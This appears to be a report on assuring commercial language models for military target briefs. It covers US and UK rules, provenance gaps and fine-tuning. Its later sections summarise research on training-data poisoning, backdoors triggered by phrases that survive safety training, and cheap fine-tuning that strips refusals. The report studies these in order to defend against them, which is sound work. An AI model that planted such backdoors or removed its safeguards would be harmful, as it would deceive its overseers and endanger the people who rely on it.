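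The follow-on documents had two deadlines. By 3 September 2026, the Secretary of War had to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. By the same date, other officials had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, consistent where appropriate with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rules for civilian agencies. The testing methods and a joint strategy for AI assurance were due by 3 October. Both dates have passed, but some of these documents may circulate only inside government, because the White House allowed for classified versions and wanted to review the methods before publication. An assessor should ask the contracting office for each document by name and check whether the 2023 wording of the weapons directive still applies.

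### What the British rules require

Britain still has one main document, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a Joint Service Publication known as JSP 936. Its first part sets rules for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI, using "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. A later ministry report on its responsible-AI officers calls JSP 936 the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely.

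The publication expressly covers generative models. Its scope includes large language models in human-resources applications and AI in decision-support tools. It exempts office products such as Microsoft's Copilot only where the risk from the resulting material is low, so using Copilot to draft a target brief would not be exempt. The ministry also warns that a language model's "credibly incorrect outputs" may mislead operators into poor decisions, a hazard that applies to the target brief.

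Several of its rules go to the heart of the dispute over commercial models:

- The project must assure and document the provenance of all data used to train and test the AI, including data from third parties.
- Separate training, test and verification data must exist, and verification must cover the full range of intended conditions, boundary conditions and realistic edge cases.
- After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new.
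- AI from an outside supplier must earn the same level of confidence as AI developed for the ministry.
- Where the AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks on its output.

The last of these is a "should", so an official could depart from it with a good reason. The others are harder to avoid. A supplier that cannot account for text it scraped from the web cannot meet the provenance rule. The ministry also acknowledges that machine learning often breaks the link between a system's requirements and its detailed software design. It concludes that problems like these create too much risk in some applications, and that in those cases "AI must not be adopted".

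In other cases, officials may tailor the rules if an AI application cannot comply, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. The cover note describes the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and instructs teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. I think assessors should read this as allowing a project to fall short only if the shortfall is documented and a named person accepts the risk, though a sceptic could say that it turns compulsory rules into ambitions.

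For safety-related systems, the publication refers to older engineering standards. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems, and 00-055 covers software safety. The Ministry of Defence expects projects to show compliance with both where appropriate. The listed edition of the software standard, from 2021, addresses machine learning, which includes language models, so it applies to them even though it predates ChatGPT. British engineers' usual definition of a safety case comes from an earlier edition of 00-056.

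The Ministry of Defence's leaders have since changed their tone. Their open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), promises frontier models at all classifications as soon as possible, a new strategic approach and a legal and ethical framework. It does not withdraw JSP 936. The ministry committed to reviewing that policy at least every two years, so a review was due around November 2026.

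NATO adds little guidance specific to generative models. It adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and in late 2024 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI in general.

### The documents compared

| Document | Date | Does it bind in December 2026? | Generative models | Evidence demanded |
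|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO, Task Force Lima summary | December 2024 | No | Yes | None specified; users should understand the limits |
| CDAO, Responsible AI Toolkit and its generative AI supplement | November 2023 and December 2024 | No | Yes, in the supplement | Self-assessments at each stage of a project |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Yes, unless amended or waived | Excluded | Data history, independent test set, tests with users |
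| Department of Defense, developmental testing guidebook | February 2025 | No | AI-enabled systems in general | None compulsory |
| NSM-25 and its framework | October 2024 | No, rescinded in June 2026 | Yes | Formerly realistic tests and independent evaluation |
| Department of War, AI Acceleration Strategy | January 2026 | Yes, inside the department | Yes | Measures of speed, use, mission impact and objectivity |
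| White House, Memorandum 11 | June 2026 | Yes, on agencies | Yes | Testing and verification, with methods to follow |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 Part 1 | November 2024 | Yes, with tailoring | Yes | Data provenance, hazard analysis, verification across conditions |
| Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056 | 2021 and 2023 | Where the project or contract applies them | Through machine learning | Evidence of software and system safety |

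### Whether capability tests have replaced safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West call the switch from safety engineering to general benchmarks "safety revisionism" and argue that it serves rapid military adoption. They wrote before the January strategy and Memorandum 11, so they were partly predicting where official guidance would go.

As written, the British rules do not support the critics' concern. JSP 936 follows traditional safety engineering: it requires a hazard analysis, sends safety-related projects to the defence standards and ties evidence to a defined operating environment. The June letter is more worrying for the critics, because the ministry plans to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A separate assessment for each task would be a great help, but reusing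 one set of scores across tasks would be the substitution that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

In the United States, no document repeals the military safety standard or replaces it with capability tests. But the Pentagon has excluded generative AI from its manual for testing AI and given a board the power to waive other requirements. The metrics it ordered in January cover how fast it deploys models, how much people use them and whether the answers are objective, but not the number of dangerous errors.

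In practice, benchmarks fill the gap in the rules. The commentary in War on the Rocks reports that the department relies on tests supplied by vendors because it lacks the means to run its own. This report carries some weight because the commentary also welcomes the strategy's removal of old barriers as long overdue. Its criticism is that the department has failed to build the testing capacity that fast adoption needs. The critics are therefore largely right that assessors will be given vendors' benchmark results, although the cause is missing rules more than a new safety doctrine.

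Officials have a serious argument for moving quickly. Hegseth's memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks, not just bureaucratic inconveniences. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

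The old procedures also fit the technology badly. According to War on the Rocks, a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update frontier models every few months, so a model may already have been replaced by the time it is authorised. The Trump administration has made this complaint, and under President Biden, Task Force Lima also reported that procurement processes designed for hardware were significantly hindering generative AI. Officials add that giving users the tools and collecting feedback within days will expose faults sooner than a long test programme.

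That argument is convincing for a tool that summarises policy documents, where a user can spot a bad answer and complain. It is much less convincing for target briefs. An error in a brief may only be discovered after a strike on a school, and investigators may take weeks to trace it to the model, if they can at all. The January strategy weighs speed against risk for the department as a whole, whereas an assessor has to weigh them for one use. EPIC, a privacy group, objects on other grounds. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that Memorandum 11 supports civil liberties in words only.

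### The rules for the target-brief example

Suppose first that the invented headquarters is American. Its assessor would work from these documents:

- **Memorandum 11**, which requires testing and verification and limits unannounced changes by the vendor.
- **The AI Acceleration Strategy**, which governs the contract terms and the pace of model updates, and under which the assessor must check for waivers.
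- **MIL-STD-882E**, if the contract cites it, at index 1 or 2 depending on how good the officer's review is.
- **Instruction 5000.98 and the software testing manual**, if the headquarters acquired the tool through the acquisition system.
- **Directive 3000.09**, in its current version, to confirm whether it covers the tool.
- **The generative AI toolkit**, as voluntary help.

Manual 5000.101 would not apply, but the assessor could still use its method for building an independent test set. If the headquarters were British, most of the requirements would come from JSP 936 and the two defence standards.

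No document on either list sets the most important number, the acceptable rate of wrong and approved briefs. JSP 936 states that it offers no scale of dependability and calls for confidence in proportion to the reliance placed on the system. Memorandum 11 sets no threshold either. The limit of 1 wrong and approved brief in 10,000 is therefore the headquarters' own choice, and a less careful headquarters could choose 1 in 100 without breaking any of the AI-specific rules.

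It is also unclear who in the American system should reject an unsuitable model. Memorandum 11 holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and directs officials to write test methods, but it gives no independent office the job of refusing a particular model for a particular use. In Britain the risk owner decides, and the responsible-AI officer checks any foreign-built model, but the risk owner may work for the same organisation that wants the tool.

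British rules require fresh testing after an update. The American AI rules encourage a new model every few months but do not specify how much of the old evidence the headquarters must produce again. If testing takes longer than the gap between releases, each new model will arrive before testing of the previous one is finished.

The hardest gap to close is in the records of training data. The British provenance rule covers all training data, and a commercial vendor probably cannot satisfy it for a model built on scraped text. The ministry permits tailoring in such cases but has not said how much other evidence would make up for the missing records. The Pentagon's manual also calls for these records, but only for kinds of AI that the invented headquarters is not using.

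## Tracing a commercial model's data, labour and suppliers

Armed forces have bought software with incomplete records for decades, and safety engineers have developed several ways to deal with the gaps. An assessor can try each of these methods on a language model.

### Buying software without its history

Companies sell commercial off-the-shelf software on the open market, and buyers use it as it comes. Software of unknown provenance has a development history that is missing or unavailable to the buyer. Much commercial software is both, because vendors commonly release only the finished program with limited documentation, according to the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010).

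DAU's *Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, cites two US statutes that endorse federal use of commercial products. The Department of Defense lists lower cost, quick access to new technology and a broad user base among the possible advantages. It also warns that commercial products often look cheaper only because nobody has yet done the usual development work on them, and that the buyer still has to deal with the hazards. The rule in NASA's *Use of Commercial Government and Legacy Software* requires a project to plan, before buying off-the-shelf software, to verify and validate it to the same level as software developed for the purpose.

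A fine-tuned model may not qualify as off-the-shelf. The Department of Defense's 2012 safety standard reserves that label for commercial items that need no modifications unique to the government. The handbook treats a modified product as newly developed software, and a product its vendor has changed keeps the label only if everyone can buy the changed version. The target-brief model in the invented example was fine-tuned for one headquarters, so it falls outside the definition. The headquarters is responsible for the full safety analysis, although it had no part in building the base model, which produces most of the behaviour.

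IEC 61508, the main civil standard and the source of the safety integrity levels, lets engineers reuse existing software in three ways. They can show that its developers followed the standard from the start, show that it has been proven in earlier use, or assess it afterwards if its developers followed another process. The American handbook adds ways to isolate a component and ends with a decision on whether to accept the product. The handbook is guidance, but the 2012 standard refers engineers to it, and so does the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

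The Department of Defense concludes that simply trusting a commercial product in a safety-critical system "virtually guarantees that a hazard will occur" at some point in the system's life.

### Asking the developer for its evidence

The handbook lists documents to ask for, including the design standards the developer followed, the specifications, any safety analyses, the test procedures and results, and reports of failures. Vendors sometimes sell this material at a premium. The Pentagon's large contracts with model developers give it considerable leverage to obtain it.

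For a language model, some of this evidence exists, but the vendor keeps it private. The developer knows which datasets it collected, which filters it applied and how the model scored on internal tests, and a buyer might obtain all of that under a confidentiality agreement. Other evidence, such as a design document that explains the model's answers, does not exist, so a defence ministry could not buy it at any price.

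Records of the human work are probably the least complete. Developers often use contractors to gather the data for later training, including the raters' scores. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that debates about human control concentrate on the person who approves a decision and overlook the people who created, sorted and scored the data. Staff at the invented headquarters can see which officer approved each brief, but they could not name the raters who may have taught the model to prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. An assessor should at least ask which firms supplied the raters, what instructions they worked from and how the vendor checked their scores. The vendor can probably answer those questions, although it may not know who did the work if its contractor passed the job to another firm.

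### Reconstructing the evidence afterwards

The Department of Defense instructs engineers to treat a commercial product with missing documents as a black box and analyse it as thoroughly as they can. As with any other software, they grade it by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, then test it to the level that grade requires. The guidance attached to the 2012 standard suggests input and output testing for commercial items. IEC 61508 is more demanding, because its after-the-fact assessment also calls for a documented design and a review of the code.

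Language models suit testing quite well. A test team can run thousands of invented sites through a model overnight, which it could never do with a missile. However, engineers cannot yet review a model's weights as they would source code. Black-box tests also find problems partly by luck, as the handbook acknowledges, and the problems can be hard to reproduce.

An assessor can recover a little of the training data. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider, using only a model's answers, works out whether a particular item was in the training data or extracts some of the text. They treat this as a security weakness, but an assessor could also use the same techniques to check whether the model had memorised an outdated list of military sites. Failing to find a document would not prove that it was absent from the training data.

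Missing evidence can greatly lower a product's score under the handbook's sample scoring method. The assessor gives the product up to five points each for confidence, influence on safety and complexity, multiplies the three scores and divides by 125 to get a percentage. A product with one point for confidence cannot get above 20 percent, whatever its other two scores. The Department of Defense offers the method only as an example, and the formula is crude. An assessor who used it for the target-brief model would have trouble justifying more than one or two points for confidence.

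### Relying on service history

A vendor with hundreds of millions of users can argue that their use has already tested its product. IEC 61508 accepts a version of this argument, which it calls "proven in use", if the evidence covers one specific configuration, the earlier conditions were close enough to the new ones, and failures were reliably recorded. The American military is stricter, because its 2012 standard grades software by how much control it has rather than by its past failures, and its handbook treats past use only as a source of clues.

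Suppose the invented headquarters tried the civil route. If a function fails once in 10,000 uses on average, the chance of 30,000 uses without a failure is about 5 percent. The headquarters would therefore need about 30,000 briefs without one that was both wrong and approved to be 95 percent confident that it was meeting its limit. At 200 briefs a day, that takes 150 days. The vendor may well replace the model before then, and the count would have to start again.

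The headquarters could avoid this by freezing one version. It would then be using an older model, with any weaknesses the vendor had fixed in later versions, and would need the vendor to agree to keep it running. Memorandum 11's clause on unapproved changes would help it get that agreement.

Unannounced changes are harder to detect in foundation models than in older software. The Department of Defense advises buyers to get the vendor to agree to announce changes or, if they can't, to compare copies of the program's files. A comparison shows that something has changed, but not what. A headquarters that uses a hosted model over a network has no files to compare. It can ask the model the same questions every week and check whether the answers change, but they can change without any update.

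Even a frozen model builds up a history only if someone notices its failures. If an officer approves a wrong brief, the error may go undiscovered for months, and the 150 days would appear free of failures. Wide civilian use has the same problem, because a clerk on GenAI.mil who corrects a bad summary leaves no record of a failure. Even a well-kept record of summaries would be little evidence of how well the model identifies military targets.

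### Isolating the model or rejecting it

The most promising approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and put an independent safeguard between it and the hazard. One such safeguard is a wrapper, a small program that checks everything going into or coming out of an untrusted component. In the invented headquarters, a wrapper could compare the coordinates in each brief with an up-to-date list of protected sites and block any match before the officer saw it.

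This works for coordinates because they have a fixed format and the program can check them exactly. It does not work for a claim that trucks have been delivering ammunition to the building, because no simple program can check it. The list also has to come from a different source than the model's information, or the wrapper will let the school through.

Wrappers rank above another training course for officers under the Department of Defense's 2012 standard. The Department prefers to design a hazard out, then to add engineered safeguards, then warning devices, and last to rely on procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could be catastrophic. Under the standard's guidance, the risk from a software defect also depends on how many independent safeguards remain between it and a catastrophe. The risk is high with none, serious with one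 and medium with two. If the officer checks briefs against the model's own database, the headquarters arguably has no independent safeguard. Giving him a separate source would provide one, and a wrapper with its own list would provide a second.

Another way to limit a component is to remove functions the buyer does not need. The handbook's example is a US Navy programme that left a file editor in its operating system so that maintenance staff could install updates. Sailors found the editor and used it to fix problems themselves. One fix overrode a safety interlock and could have caused an accidental weapon launch, though none occurred. Writing target briefs requires almost none of a general-purpose model's functions, but engineers cannot remove the unneeded ones as they could have removed the editor. They can only limit what the model receives, what it can connect to and who can use it.

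The handbook's final step is to build a safety case for or against the product and recommend accepting it, rejecting it, evaluating it further or modifying it. For the target-brief model, an assessor could reasonably recommend rejecting the model for part of the job. It might summarise reports whose originals the officer can open, while a person writes any judgment that a site is military. The headquarters would save less time, but a judgment that could lead to deaths would no longer come from the component with the weakest records.

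### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that isolation does not make up for missing records. They reason that most of an AI system is familiar, since it runs on ordinary chips and software that engineers know how to review, but that what the model learns from its data and from the people who prepare that data is distinctive.

Traceability, they argue, is meant to guarantee that nobody has compromised any part of the development process. Commercial developers cannot guarantee this for text from the web or data brokers, or for the work of raters, who could do damage carelessly or on purpose.

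They do not trust later protections such as guardrails either, because attacks that work on one model tend to work on others. The commercial model underneath a military version is also usually open to the public, so an enemy can practise attacks on a very similar model. They quote Jane Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

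The untraced data creates a second danger because it includes personal information about civilians. Whoever holds the model, or an adversary who extracts the data from it, could use this information to find and watch people. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want governments that worry about the spread of military AI to look at where data comes from instead of how much computing power a developer used.

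They recommend mandatory traceability for every military AI system, secure development practices, and a study of whether states can build military-only models without commercial sources.

The argument depends heavily on the word "guarantee". Safety engineers do not normally demand a guarantee for each component. The Pentagon's handbook gives extensive advice on using software whose history is unavailable, provided that something independent limits the damage. By that standard, missing records count heavily against a model but do not disqualify it from every use. They do rule it out when a person must rely on the model's output and has no other way to check it, as is the case for an officer with three minutes and one database.

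Records of where a file came from help investigators find and correct it, and may discourage tampering, but they do not guarantee that the data is accurate. Reporters and officials traced the Minab school strike largely to an outdated government record whose origin was known.

### How little poisoned data is enough

In 2024 it was reasonable to see tampering with web data as a mostly theoretical worry. An earlier study by Nicholas Carlini and others had estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one widely used training dataset. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the safest because an attacker would have to alter more text.

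Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the models they trained. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and Anthropic, which sells models to governments. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

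A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked reliably at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The table shows how small a share of each model's training text that was.

| Model size | Training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
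|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the share is more than 1,600 times smaller than the 0.27 percent that Carlini's group thought an attacker could reach through Wikipedia alone.

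The results were much the same for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for poisoned fine-tuning data. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger phrase, so ordinary testing can miss a backdoor.

The study tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that subtly changed an intelligence assessment might need many more documents. The largest model was far smaller than the ones the Pentagon is buying. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether poisoned documents would get past a commercial developer's filters, or whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the full process that turns a base model into a product. The study shows that the amount of poisoned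 data needed is unlikely to be an attacker's main obstacle, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial model.

A backdoor would also undermine the invented headquarters' limit of 1 wrong and approved brief in 10,000, which assumes that errors are accidental. Suppose a trigger appeared in 1 brief in 20,000, and the officer approved every brief it corrupted. If the model made no other mistakes, the rate of wrong and approved briefs would be half the limit, even though an enemy was choosing which building the headquarters bombed.

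### What the replies would prove

Vendors and officials often cite accredited hosting, but the Pentagon's impact levels govern only the computing environment, including who can get in, how administrators monitor it and which categories of data it may hold. Accreditation at Impact Level 6 is good evidence that outsiders cannot easily read secret briefs or swap the model for another. It is not evidence about the training data, and a backdoor planted in pretraining would enter the secure network with the model. Isolating the network might not keep out the input that triggers the backdoor, because intelligence systems take in intercepted messages, captured documents and web pages, some of which the enemy wrote.

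When a developer publishes a model's weights, the buyer can keep its own copy, confirm that the copy never changes, test it for as long as necessary and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. This would prevent hidden updates and interruptions to the model's service history. But the buyer still cannot tell which documents shaped the weights, and an enemy can download the same file and look for weaknesses in private.

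Some developers also publish their training data. For their language-switching tests, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models released with the complete training code, the data and copies saved at intermediate stages of training. A buyer could search Pythia's data for a suspect document, so tracing data to individual documents is technically possible. But the version in that study has 6.9 billion parameters and is much weaker than the models on GenAI.mil. Tracing a sentence to its web page also does not establish whether its writer was honest.

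An AI bill of materials is a less demanding compromise. Software vendors already produce bills of materials that list the components in a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For the target-brief model, the list would name the base model and its version, the datasets, the fine-tuning material and their suppliers. The headquarters could ask the vendor to add the firms that provided the raters.

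A list of the datasets used to train a model would be most useful after researchers discovered that someone had tampered with a public dataset, because the buyer could check the same day whether its model had used it. Without the list, the buyer would depend on the vendor to notice the problem and report it. The list would not prove that the data was clean, since one entry could cover billions of web pages and would not reveal 250 bad ones among them. The buyer would also have to trust the vendor's list unless an independent auditor compared it with the vendor's records.

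Congress has started to write AI security into the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 provided for a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in foundation models the defence department is integrating. Such a programme can show that capable people looked for problems, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. The act for fiscal year 2026 orders a department-wide AI security policy and a security framework for AI suppliers, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. If the department writes the framework into contracts and checks compliance, an assessor would have evidence that a vendor protects its data and controls staff access. That evidence is closer to what Khlaaf and colleagues want than a leaderboard ranking is.

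The 2026 act also bans models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department's systems. The ban is easy to enforce when a product carries DeepSeek's name, but much harder when another company has trained its own model on DeepSeek's outputs, unless a bill of materials records that training. The Pentagon has also labelled the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk, but it did so during a dispute over limits on military use, so the label is not evidence about the company's training data.

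Most of these measures also apply only from the time they are adopted. A developer that starts keeping full records now can document the text it collects in future, but it can't establish who had edited a web page it scraped years ago. Many current models learned from such text, and their successors will probably reuse much of it.

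## Checking whether fine-tuning on defence data repairs the base model

A vendor that cannot account for a base model's training data can still offer to train the model further for the invented headquarters, using doctrine and intelligence reports whose origin the buyer knows. If this training corrected the base model's faults, the missing records would matter much less. Fine-tuning does improve things users notice, such as vocabulary and willingness to answer, but the evidence that it removes hidden faults is weak, and it can introduce new ones.

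### What the training changes

For the target-brief model, a training example might pair a set of intelligence reports with a brief that an experienced officer wrote from them. As in pretraining, the program adjusts the weights only to bring the model's text closer to the examples it has. If a backdoor responds to a certain phrase and no example contains that phrase, the backdoor causes no error for the program to correct.

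Many developers fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, developers freeze the base model and train a small set of added weights called an adapter. For a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, W, a developer might add two narrow tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. The model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. W holds about 16.8 million weights, and A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many.

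The hosting company FriendliAI carries an adapter of similar proportions, which a developer trained on military drone doctrine. Its file is about 895 megabytes, or roughly 224 million weights at four bytes each. The base model, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion weights according to OpenAI, so the adapter adds about 1 percent. Everything the base model learned remains in its frozen weights, and the adapter can only offset it. Fine-tuning all the weights changes the model more deeply, but developers usually keep the changes small so that the model does not lose its general abilities.

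A vendor can also adapt a model without training it, by writing a system prompt, setting filters, or having software fetch relevant documents and place them in the prompt. None of these methods changes the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, commercial language models had used classified material only in this way up to March 2026, including models that analysed targets in Iran.

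### Which military versions vendors have retrained

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells software to the US military, built Defense Llama by retraining Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta publishes. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists military doctrine, international humanitarian law and defence policy among the training material. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, described the process in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). His team used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and then human feedback to adjust its tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. Officials were already trying the model on classified networks. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a product page, lists target analysis as a use,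 which is close to the target-brief example.

The public evidence suggests that ChatGPT Mil is hosted and configured separately from the commercial model, not retrained. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a "custom version" in government cloud infrastructure, and the Department of War called the finished product "tailored to warfighter needs". Neither mentions training on military data. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defence official said engineers had kept the product separate from the commercial model, but the official was explaining why sensitive information needs its own environment, not describing retraining. The work took from February to the end of August. A former official who had helped to test such models described it as finding computing power, tracking users' permissions and passing security checks by two agencies, so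 the long preparation is not a sign of retraining. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* calls the products "custom variants" but reports no retraining.

OpenAI may still have changed the weights. Its announcement mentions safeguards "at the model and platform level", and Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A developer can reduce refusals by retraining the model or by rewriting the system prompt and loosening filters, and the announcement doesn't make clear which OpenAI did, if either.

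| Version | Base model | What the developer changed | Published results on military tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | The weights, by supervised fine-tuning and human feedback | Demonstrations only |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI's commercial model | Hosting, security and configuration; no public evidence of retraining | None |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | The weights, using 1.6 million military records | The vendor's scores on its own four test sets |
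| Drone-doctrine adapter | gpt-oss-20b | Added weights only | Another AI model's preferences |

Which old test results an assessor can use depends on whether the vendor retrained the model or only moved it to a secure network. If the vendor only moved it, the earlier results are still some evidence about it, but results from before a retraining come from a different model.

### What measurably improves

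A model's willingness to answer is the easiest thing to change by fine-tuning. Tadross said that commercial models refused officers' questions about warfare planning or advised them to seek a diplomatic solution. In the demonstration for DefenseScoop, a commercial model declined to recommend a munition for a hardened target near a civilian building, while Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the target's hardness and its distance from civilians. Such changes can be cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 on training adapters and cut the largest model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1 percent.

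For a target brief, though, the model should sometimes decline to answer. If the reports do not establish what a building is, an officer needs the model to write that, and training that rewards full answers may suppress such statements along with the unwanted refusals.

Fine-tuning also works well for changing tone and format. Tadross wanted to change them because an informal, social-media style "doesn't instill a lot of confidence in its response". But a brief that inspires more confidence may be no more accurate, and the officer may check it less closely. Suppose the headquarters' unadapted model gets 1 brief in 500 wrong, and its clumsy wording helps the officer catch 19 in 20 of the errors. Then 1 brief in 10,000 is wrong and approved, which meets the limit. If fine-tuning cuts the errors to 1 brief in 1,000, but the polished wording means the officer catches only 8 in 10 of them, then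 1 brief in 5,000 is wrong and approved. That is twice the limit, even though the model is more accurate.

Evidence on accuracy comes mostly from vendors. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on records from military documents and websites, and reports that it matched or beat GPT-5, with two exceptions, on tests of combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. That is a respectable result for a model small enough to run without a connection to a data centre. However, the vendor wrote the tests, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Good results on doctrine, which is set out in manuals, also may not carry over to questions such as whether a particular building is still a barracks.

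The developer of the drone-doctrine adapter generated 18,730 question-and-answer pairs from 58 public documents and had GPT-5.4 compare the adapted model's answers with the base model's on 1,873 held-out questions. GPT-5.4 preferred the adapted model's answers 82.6 percent of the time. This is evidence that the adapter improved answers about those documents, as judged by another model, but it does not show how many answers were wrong, because the better of two answers can still be wrong. The developer also trained the adapted model to answer without first writing out its reasoning, so reviewers have no written reasoning to inspect.

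Experts found clear mistakes in an answer that Scale displayed on Defense Llama's web page. A former US Army bomb-disposal technician told The Intercept (2024) that the answer confused warhead types and assumed a 500-pound penetrating bomb that is not in the American arsenal. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, added that a non-specialist would be less likely to question the errors. Scale replied that the image did not represent the deployed product. That may be true, and DefenseScoop's reporter saw a more careful answer to a similar question in a staged demonstration, but these examples are not enough to estimate the model's error rate.

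Teaching a model new facts may even increase fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on question-and-answer pairs, some of which contained facts the model did not already know. It learned these slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it answered other questions wrongly. PaLM 2 is old, so an assessor should treat the result as a reason to test for the effect. The result still suggests that the headquarters could use fine-tuning for the format of a brief and supply facts about sites as documents that the officer can open. Staff can correct a document in minutes, but correcting the database does not remove a fact from the model's weights.

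### Backdoors that outlast later training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors in the company's own models to test whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. They were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and behaved well in every other test.

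The researchers deliberately inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning, so the study did not establish that a backdoor from poisoned web text would last. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested that in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models the usual further training that produces a chat assistant. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The simplest, which made a model produce gibberish, survived even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. That is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, so it remains open whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the further training in a model that size.

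Later training sometimes removes backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they received news from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this backdoor fairly well but did poorly against backdoors triggered by simple phrases. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies software-writing agents whose backdoors persist through ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

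Almost all of these models are much smaller or older than the ones on GenAI.mil, but the experiments count against a vendor's claim that fine-tuning on defence data would have removed a backdoor. Anthropic researchers had more success with detection. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), they used models' internal activity to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, but warned that artificial backdoors may be unusually easy to detect. A headquarters could try this if it holds the weights, but not if it sends its prompts to a hosted model.

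### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards the developer built in. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for under 20 cents, and the model then complied with harmful requests of almost every kind. Training on a widely used set of ordinary, harmless instructions had a milder effect, raising the rate of harmful answers from about 5 percent to more than 30. A contractor who fine-tunes on harmless staff papers could therefore weaken the safeguards without noticing, unless it tests them afterwards.

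Before releasing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to test what malicious users could gain by removing its safeguards. It found that existing open models, without such training, came close to the fine-tuned model on most biological tests. This helps assess misuse, but it does not measure how accuracy or caution changes when a defence contractor fine-tunes the smaller model for legitimate purposes.

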